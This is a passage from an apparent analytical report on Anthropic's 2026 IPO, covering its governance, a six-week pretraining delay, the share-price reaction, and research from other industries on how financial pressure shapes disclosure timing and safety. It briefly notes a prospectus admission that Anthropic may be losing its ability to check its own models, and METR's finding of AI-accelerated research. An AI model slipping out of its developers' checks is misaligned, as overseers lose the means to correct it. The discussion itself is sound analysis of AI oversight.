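Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a catastrophic accident could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic would have to pay the uninsured part, and outsiders would bear any harm beyond what it could pay.

Anthropic had a legal reason to list so many dangers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Apple's shareholders are suing under a different law, which requires them to prove intent. A warning is easy to include and may prevent a lawsuit, so a general statement about human extinction is weak evidence of how worried the managers are. The admission that Anthropic may be losing its ability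 to check its own models is more informative because it is more specific and more embarrassing.

The clearest example of safety costing Anthropic money is its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases.

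The prospectus also disclosed a training delay of more than a month. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst had already told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models.

The same analyst called safety central to Anthropic's brand. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) presents the company's unusual legal structure as part of its commitment to safety. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals often became more interested in that practice after losing candidates over it. On this account, a safeguard can offset some of its cost by attracting staff and customers.

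Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business. Nolan, however, calls the risk section perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. The warnings are extraordinary compared with those of other companies, but Mowshowitz finds them mild compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

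The criticism about costs is more serious. A company that tells investors to expect few sacrifices will attract shareholders who want few sacrifices, and they may feel cheated if the company later gives up revenue to reduce a risk. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed its own training run, so Mowshowitz was right that the prospectus understated what the company would do, at least if the delay was expensive.

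Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In his November essay, Amodei warned against the extreme form of this process, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic was therefore asking investors to fund a kind of development that its chief executive wanted the law to limit.

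### Who can insist on a delay

Anthropic's chief executive can order a delay, as Amodei did, but it is less clear who could impose one on a chief executive who didn't want it.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh profit against the interests of people it affects and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty helps protect its directors legally if they delay a model at shareholders' expense, but it does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, a court will accept an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people harmed by a model cannot use it unless they own stock. In a company of Anthropic's size, shareholders need at least $2 million of shares to sue.

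The Long-Term Benefit Trust can do more because it elects four of the seven directors, although one of the four needs additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees cannot order a delay themselves. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To bring one about, they would have to choose directors who favoured caution, and those directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive.

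The trust has sometimes lacked a majority on the board. In early October, one of its four seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had split over a delay.

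The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. Loops found that before the IPO these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trust time to act through its directors but doesn't let it veto the actions.

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes and elects the other three directors. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg reported that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic designed it partly to protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

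Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes on only a few matters. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these votes would break ties on some corporate issues. The votes may matter most if the founders try to overrule the trust.

| Group | Financial interest | Power over a delay |
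|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | About 240 million ordinary shares each | Hold 50.1% of general votes and elect three directors |
| Trustees | Supposed to have none | Elect four directors but do not manage the company |
| Employees | Shares and options | Vote on a few matters and can threaten to leave |
| Amazon, Google and chip suppliers | Non-voting shares and sales to Anthropic | Have contract rights but no general vote |
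| Public shareholders | Ordinary shares | Can sell, but cannot outvote the founders |

Doubts about the trust began before the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. loops examined the charter in October and found no way to remove the trust's special share without the trust's consent, so any such power had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

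A delay is more secure if the founders want it. Shareholders who object can then do little except sell. The trust's directors can impose a delay that the founders oppose, but the founders may be able to get it reversed with the employees' support. OpenAI's staff had no votes in November 2023 but defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and may also have a vote.

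This arrangement protects safety only as far as the founders' judgment does. It frees the founders from financial pressure by outside shareholders who want quick returns, but not from the pressure of their own wealth.

### Conflicts of interest

At the IPO price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what a founder personally loses if the share price falls, but it also creates another reason to care about the price. Together the seven founders intend to give away shares worth about $112 billion, so a 1% fall would leave about $1.1 billion less for their chosen causes. A founder who thinks that money will save lives may find a fall harder to accept than one who planned to spend it on luxuries.

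Anthropic also put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. Charities gain when Anthropic does well if they hope for grants from the fund, the founders or the staff.

This makes it harder to find trustees with no interest in the share price. A trustee can meet the standard of financial disinterest that Anthropic sets in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and still run a charity that might receive some of the money. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. That background might help him take the public interest seriously, but it also places him in a field that stands to gain from Anthropic's success.

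The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty at the time of the listing. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may therefore depend on Anthropic's staff, who own shares, to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

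The trustees must have no financial interest, but this requirement does not apply to the directors they elect. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in shares. Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director of a public benefit corporation who is balancing profit against the public purpose.

Anthropic's suppliers bought more shares when it listed. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm paid $26 billion for non-voting stock in a private sale alongside the IPO. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom spent about $1 billion on shares in Anthropic, which pays for Broadcom's equipment and may also borrow money from Broadcom. A supplier that also owns shares can gain from a bigger training run even if the resulting model is a poor investment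 for other shareholders.

The private sale also removed some conditions on Anthropic's funding. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and paid $10 billion of it when the sale closed. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and paid half of that immediately. Anthropic therefore got $12.5 billion without having to reach the remaining milestones. Zinner notes that suppliers still have contractual rights over funding and unpaid rent, but that nothing shows they have used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

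The money gives Anthropic more freedom to wait, and a six-week delay doesn't threaten it. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and private sale, and Mowshowitz estimated in October that it already had $131 billion. Together, those sums would cover more than three times the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers in the 12 months after September 2026, before counting any revenue.

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the long term, nearly all on computing. It can pay only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders could make new funding more expensive by selling their shares. A one-year training delay would test Anthropic's independence far more than a six-week delay.

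### From a weaker promise to a declared threshold

Anthropic made the first relevant safety decision in February 2026, long before it listed, when it dropped its original promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said that some future safeguards might be difficult or impossible without collective action. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead.

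The new policy still allowed for a delay. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic would slow down if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Any delay therefore depends on a judgment that the leaders are free to make either way, because a company can nearly always find a test on which a rival is ahead.

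Competition explains the change better than any specific payment does. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month, so it did not need to change the policy to get the money. It also refused to give way to the Pentagon that month, which shows it was willing to lose customers over some principles. But investors had just put in that sum, and a promise to stop training would have become more expensive to keep as the company grew.

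Also in February, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. This gave more power to people who might insist on caution, but Anthropic had loosened a written rule, so they no longer had a fixed promise to enforce.

On 5 November, two weeks before the IPO, the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated from internal company data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

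Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a valid safety argument, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. The redactions would also protect a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if a company-wide speed-up is observed or expected. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

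The listing may have encouraged this disclosure. METR had just said publicly that an earlier company report was too mild, and Anthropic was about to sell shares under a law that makes it easy to sue over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so without the IPO it could have waited until February to update its August report. But METR's criticism might have prompted a quick response even if Anthropic had been staying private.

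It is also unclear whether the label hurt the share price. A safety researcher might read it as a warning that AI development was becoming hard to control, but an investor who accepted the business plan Mowshowitz describes could read it as evidence that the plan was working. A company normally has a financial reason to avoid an alarming risk rating, but this one may have made the shares more attractive.

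Anthropic also launched a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, in the first half of November. The launch came just before the share sale, which fits the hypothesis that financial stakes speed up releases. But there is no evidence that Anthropic cut its testing to make the date, and the leading companies were all releasing models every few weeks.

The IPO followed on 19 November. Anthropic sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, excluding extra shares for the banks that ran the sale. A price 1% lower would have cost it roughly $800 million. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock, so nearly all of the wealth of founders, staff and early investors remained exposed to later changes in the share price.

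### What the delay involved

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

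Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic also said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse.

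The argument behind these steps is that a leading company can make the whole industry more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which competitors will copy responsible behaviour if it attracts good staff and customers. He opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

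The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and prepare a better training run for January.

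Lifland's group expected more from a different step described in the same essay. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay fully automated research by about two months and the office automation by three and a half to five. Lifland supports these waiting periods but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

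A delay can still be useful even if it barely changes when dangerous models arrive. For example, security work that Anthropic finishes in January can stop someone from stealing a model in February, regardless of the wider timetable. The forecast measures the time gained, but not how Anthropic uses it.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader using the name Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next six weeks refining those models anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, considered the transfer of researchers a real sacrifice. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the announcement, but METR or another evaluator with access to Anthropic's staff could compare the original schedule with how the company actually used its computers in December.

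Amodei also had a political reason to publicise the delay. He was asking for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors as well, and that request is more convincing from a company that has already accepted some delay. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). If Sacks is right that such rules would protect Anthropic from competition, its shareholders would benefit.

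### Why the shares rose

Before concluding that investors approved of the delay, one would want to know how the shares moved on an ordinary day. An event study like those used for Google and Apple needs months of earlier prices, but Anthropic had traded for only six days, so nobody can yet estimate how closely the stock follows the market.

The shares closed at roughly $97 on 19 November, about 17% above the offer price, and fell about 8% the next day to $88.91. They dropped below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price. A gain of that size takes more than five successive rises of 7%, so most of the recovery came at other times. If the stock's normal daily moves have a standard deviation of 4%, which seems low given this record, a 7% rise is within the range that covers 95%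 of days.

The IPO also put only about 6% of the company's shares on the public market. When few shares are available to trade, a small number of eager buyers can move the price a lot.

The 7% figure is for the opening price, which reflects everything investors had learned since the market closed on Friday. Over that weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. The rumours had some basis, since on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An investor who believed the rumours on 30 November had reason to think Anthropic's models were more powerful than the public knew.

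The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so anyone who had read it should already have allowed for much of the cost. The essay added the six-week minimum, the January date and the transfer of staff. Small clarifications like these rarely justify a large change in a company's value.

The size of the rise is also hard to explain by the delay's direct effects. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $183 million a day. Suppose the next model would raise that by 10% and the delay postpones it by the full 42 days. The lost revenue is

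$183 million × 10% × 42 ≈ $770 million.

At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 7% rise added roughly $105 billion, more than a hundred times the lost revenue. For a lower risk of accidents to explain that rise, investors would have had to expect a very large reduction. If they had thought there was a 20% chance of an accident that would wipe out the company, a 7% rise would mean they thought the delay had cut it to about 14%. Hardly anyone believes that six weeks of security and alignment work can reduce the risk that much.

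Investors might have treated the delay as a sign of strength. A company that fears losing customers next month does not usually postpone its next model, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model and a great deal of cash. This reading fits critics' old complaint that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted the complaint after Anthropic suggested a global slowdown in June. An essay that says AI is overtaking people in one field after another can reassure an investor who wants growth.

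If that is why the shares rose, investors were rewarding Anthropic's lead, not its caution. Investors' support would then disappear when it was most needed, because a company that had fallen behind would look weak if it delayed a model. Before the IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic must weigh a public purpose against profit.

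Shares in other companies could help separate these explanations. If investors expected a slower industry, chip makers' shares should have fallen on the same news. If they thought Anthropic was pulling ahead, its competitors' shares should have fallen, although Alphabet's large stake in Anthropic would make the result harder to interpret. The encryption rumours would complicate both comparisons.

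The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution, but it may still influence executives. Google's and Apple's shares fell after they announced bad news, but Anthropic's rose after Amodei announced a delay. Other chief executives saw this, and some may conclude that a short delay would not seriously hurt their own share price, even if Anthropic's rose for another reason.

January will be a better test because Anthropic will either begin training or extend the delay, and investors will have had longer to judge the company and absorb the news about encryption. An extension would also reveal more about Anthropic than the original announcement did, because it would give competitors more time to catch up.

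## Evidence from other industries on news timing, targets and deadlines

AI companies have made few decisions like Anthropic's training delay, but other industries have decades of records. Researchers have studied chief executives about to sell shares, companies close to missing a profit forecast, and drug regulators nearing a deadline. Most of these studies measure when companies announce news, which doesn't necessarily affect anyone's safety, but a few count injuries to workers or harm to patients.

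### News in the months when shares vest

A chief executive who is about to sell shares wants the price to be high that week. But good news around the time of share sales doesn't prove that the sales influenced the news, because executives may sell after good news has raised the price.

Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* by using vesting dates. A company sets these dates when it grants the shares, on average about three years before they vest, when its board can hardly predict which month will bring good news. Yet the dates strongly affect sales. In 57% of the months in which a chief executive's shares vested, the executive sold some. So if companies release more news in vesting months, the news cannot have caused the vesting, and the expected sale is a likely cause of the extra news.

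In its simplest form, the calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of an expected sale = (N₁ − N₀)/(S₁ − S₀)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the average numbers of news items in months with and without vesting, and S₁ and S₀ are the fractions of those months in which the chief executive sells. After adjusting for other influences, Edmans and colleagues found that vesting raised the chance of a sale by about 11 percentage points. They also found that an expected sale added 0.57 news items to an average of 2.8 a month, an increase of 20%. Multiplying 0.57 by 0.11 gives the effect of a vesting month itself, which is about 0.06 items, or one extra item in every 16 vesting months.

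The sample contained 337,547 news releases by US companies. The increase appeared only in news whose timing a company can choose, such as product announcements and conferences, and not in news such as annual meetings. It also appeared only in positive news. Companies released less news in the months just before and just after, which suggests they moved announcements rather than making more of them.

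A typical news item raised the share price by 0.4% over 16 days, and part of that rise disappeared within a month. When companies released news around a vesting date, the chief executive usually sold shares within days. An executive with $5.3 million of shares and options vesting gained only about $21,000 a year. Edmans and colleagues do not claim to have found a serious conflict between executives and shareholders.

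A company's annual routine could produce a similar pattern. If it grants shares and launches products every September, old grants will keep vesting in the launch month even if nobody times the launches to match. The study adjusts for the calendar month, but that removes only seasonal patterns that companies share. However, the effect disappeared in months when the only thing to vest was options with an exercise price above the market price. The executive had nothing worth selling in those months, but the company's routine was presumably the same, which suggests that routine doesn't explain the effect.

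### News around option awards

Executives have the opposite incentive on the day they receive options. The company usually sets the exercise price at that day's share price, so a low price lets the executive buy shares more cheaply later. In *CEO Stock Option Awards and the Timing of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, Aboody and Kasznik (2000) studied 2,039 awards that 572 companies made on fixed schedules between 1992 and 1996. Share prices, analysts' forecasts and the companies' announcements suggested that executives brought bad news forward and held good news until after the award.

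The average award was 65,000 options, and lowering the exercise price by $1 was worth $44,200 to the executive, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999). The gain is less than $65,000 because the options might never be worth exercising.

The fixed schedules matter because they rule out backdating, in which a company picks the award date in hindsight. In share prices alone, backdating can look like carefully timed news. *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* examined unscheduled awards and found that share prices tended to fall before them and rise afterwards. Even the part of the movement that came from the market as a whole followed this pattern. Executives could hardly have predicted that, so some companies had probably backdated awards to a day when the price had been low.

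Aboody and Kasznik had less direct evidence about announcements than about prices. Edmans and colleagues point out that one important comparison used only 70 earnings forecasts. But Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018) found a similar pattern, with negative forecasts before scheduled awards and positive ones after. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* found more good news before executives used their options and sold the shares. It found more bad news before they used their options and kept the shares, when a low price can reduce their tax. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened corporate reporting, reduced this behaviour but did not end it.

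### Holding back bad news

If managers release good news as it arrives but hold back bad news, investors will receive more bad news at once. Share prices should then fall more on bad news than they rise on good. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found this difference when companies changed their dividends or issued forecasts, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. However, they had to infer the delay from prices. A dividend cut might instead cause a large fall because companies cut dividends only when they are in serious trouble.

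Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, used unusually heavy short selling as a sign of hidden bad news. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so unusually heavy short selling suggests that some investors have learned of a problem. Companies with more of this short selling disclosed less bad news. The tendency was weaker where the risk of a lawsuit was higher, and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. Short sellers are sometimes wrong, so this measure has its own errors. Still, the result suggests that lawsuits like the one over Siri may bring bad news out sooner, even if they also discourage companies from promising dates.

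Executives may also hold bad news until the wider economic news is bad too, according to research described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Peter DeMarzo* (2012). Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2025) found delays even among the most able managers, and that lenders and investors tolerate these delays more readily at companies with a culture of integrity.

Friday is supposed to be another good time to bury bad news. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared earnings announcements on Fridays with those on other weekdays. The immediate price reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays, the delayed reaction was 70% stronger, and trading volume was 8% lower. They concluded that the approaching weekend distracted investors. In an earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, they also found that Friday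 announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of expectations, so if 30% of announcements on other days fell short, about 44% of Friday's would.

Later research has challenged the idea that Friday itself causes the weak reaction. The effect came only from announcements made after trading closed on Friday, and the companies that made them also got weaker reactions on other days. The cause may therefore be the kind of company that reports on a Friday evening. A company could still choose Friday because it believes investors will react less.

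### What executives would give up to meet a forecast

Investors compare listed companies' profits with analysts' forecasts every three months. eBay's shares fell 22% after the company missed the average forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives about what their companies would do to avoid missing a target. 80% said they might cut spending on areas like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they might delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. 78% said they would give up some value to make profits steadier from year to year.

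One question described a project with a 16% return at a company that needed 12%. If the company invested $100 million for a year, it would get back $116 million, which is worth about $103.6 million today, so refusing the project would give up about $3.6 million. On average, executives put the chance of accepting the project at 80% if the company would still exactly meet the forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss by 10 cents a share.

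When the company was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway, the chance of acceptance was lower still, at 52%. An executive who cared only about meeting the forecast would then have had no reason to refuse the project. Many executives evidently dislike any fall in reported profit, whether or not it takes the company below the forecast.

Only about one in ten of the executives invited to take the survey responded, and people don't always do what they say they would. The survey also took place around the time of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when it was easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the accounts. The answers could be biased in either direction, since few executives would exaggerate their willingness to make bad decisions. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, concluded that companies chasing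 earnings targets destroy more value than investors lost in the big fraud cases of the time. A survey can show that a practice is common, but it is weak evidence for how much value the practice destroys in total.

The executives' reasons mostly concerned investors and reputation. Eighty-six per cent wanted credibility with investors, 82% wanted to support the share price, and 77% mentioned the management team's reputation. Only 40% said meeting targets helped employees earn bonuses. Several explained in interviews that bonuses depended on separate internal targets, which were harder to reach than the analysts' forecasts. Executives may also prefer not to admit to caring about bonuses.

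### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether earnings targets affect workplace injuries. They matched companies' earnings with injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, collected from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 annual records from individual workplaces, such as shops and factories, at 868 companies.

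Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider reports the difference as one worker in 24 injured, compared with one in 27. The rate peaked where a small extra effort could decide whether a company met its forecast. General success or hardship would not easily explain this pattern. If struggling companies had more accidents, for example, injuries should have been highest at those that missed their forecasts.

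In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel offer two explanations for injuries at companies that just met forecasts. Injuries at these companies were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each worker produced more, which suggests a faster pace or longer hours. The data didn't show whether a particular company had cut safety training or something else, such as advertising.

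The study has nothing like a vesting date set years in advance, so its causal argument is weaker than that of Edmans and colleagues. A demanding manager might cause injuries by pushing workers too hard and also be good at hitting forecasts, even if the forecasts didn't cause the injuries. The injury data also come from employers, and a company willing to distort its profits might underreport injuries too, in which case the true difference would be larger than 12%.

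The link between earnings targets and more injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. In the first section's model, L, the company's own loss from an accident, is larger in these cases, which suggests that financial stakes can also favour safety.

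Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where the company's own oversight was weak and few workers belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts took part. Analysts could usefully scrutinize a company all year and still put pressure on it in a quarter when it is slightly behind. However, well-run companies might attract more analysts, so the link between analyst coverage and fewer injuries may not be causal.

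### Drug approvals close to a deadline

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency aims to finish each review by a deadline. It later judged its performance by how many ordinary applications it decided within ten months and how many urgent ones within six. Approvals then bunched just before those deadlines.

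Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had more than five times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. This estimate was very uncertain because so few drugs are ever withdrawn. Drugs with worrying test results may also take longer to review, and so would be approved near the deadline even if the deadline did not affect the quality of the decision.

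FDA researchers disputed the finding within months (Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, 2008). Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. FDA researchers challenged the original finding again in 2017 (Schick and colleagues), and the dispute is unresolved. Agency staff know the FDA's records well, but they also have an interest in defending its reviews.

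*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studies deadlines that were not set by law. It covers 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.6% of approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In the United States, 45% more approvals came in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods. Approvals surged before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

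Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. Cohen and colleagues tested several explanations other than rushed reviews. December drugs were no more novel than others, and adjusting for how widely Americans used each drug made little difference. Companies also didn't seem to be timing riskier applications to get a hurried December decision, since applications whose submission dates made them due in December had no more problems than others.

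The main weakness is the data on harm. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report adverse effects haphazardly, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The US estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 50%. The European estimate is similar in size and more precise.

Cohen and colleagues use these figures to estimate deaths. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and comparable drugs approved at other times have about 1,200 reports each. An extra 20% for the December drugs comes to about 18,500 reports, and 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. The estimate assumes that a slower review would have prevented every additional reported death. It also leaves out patients helped by earlier approval, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the hurried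 approvals did more harm than good.

No regulator in the study had a formal quota of approvals to meet by December. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so staff who wanted to improve its annual figures would have had reason to hurry then. Cohen and colleagues think the reviewers wanted to clear their desks before a natural break. An approval is also visible evidence of work, whereas few people notice the harm that a rejection prevents. Drug companies had a great deal of money at stake in these decisions, but the reviewers were not paid more for approving a drug before the holidays, so a date can evidently make people hurry even when they have nothing to gain financially.

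### Moving an announcement, a product or the testing

Executives who delay a finished model's launch to coincide with a share sale may profit at other investors' expense without making the model more dangerous. Cutting testing short to launch early may raise the risk. Most research on disclosure cannot distinguish these cases because it counts announcements without examining the product.

| Study | What people apparently changed | Harm measured |
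|---|---|---|
| Edmans and colleagues | Dates of announcements | None |
| Aboody and Kasznik | Dates and tone of announcements | None |
| Kothari and colleagues | Dates of bad news | None |
| DellaVigna and Pollet | Day of earnings announcements | None |
| Graham and colleagues | Spending and start dates of projects | None |
| Caskey and Ozel | Workloads and spending | Injuries to workers |
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | Date and perhaps quality of reviews | Safety withdrawals and warnings |
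| Cohen and colleagues | Date and perhaps quality of reviews | Reports of adverse effects |

Edmans and colleagues argue that short-term pressure is most likely to affect when companies release news, since moving an announcement is legal and takes little effort. Evidence that executives do this is therefore weak evidence that they would also cut testing. Vesting does seem to affect some more costly decisions. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found that investment grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares and options were vesting. Ladika and Sautner (2016) found that investment fell at companies that let options vest early in response to an accounting change, but neither study measured safety.

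When a company reschedules an announcement, the product's release date is more likely to move with it in AI than in most industries. A carmaker may show a new car a year before selling it, but an AI developer often gives the public access to a model within hours of announcing it. An AI executive who wanted good news before a share sale would have to release the model early, or announce it and make customers wait, as Apple did with Siri.

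Withholding bad news can also be dangerous when the news is about safety. If a company doesn't disclose that its model will help with cyberattacks, the model itself is unchanged, but customers miss a warning they could have acted on. When a company withholds a disappointing sales figure, the harm falls on investors instead.

### What carries over to AI companies

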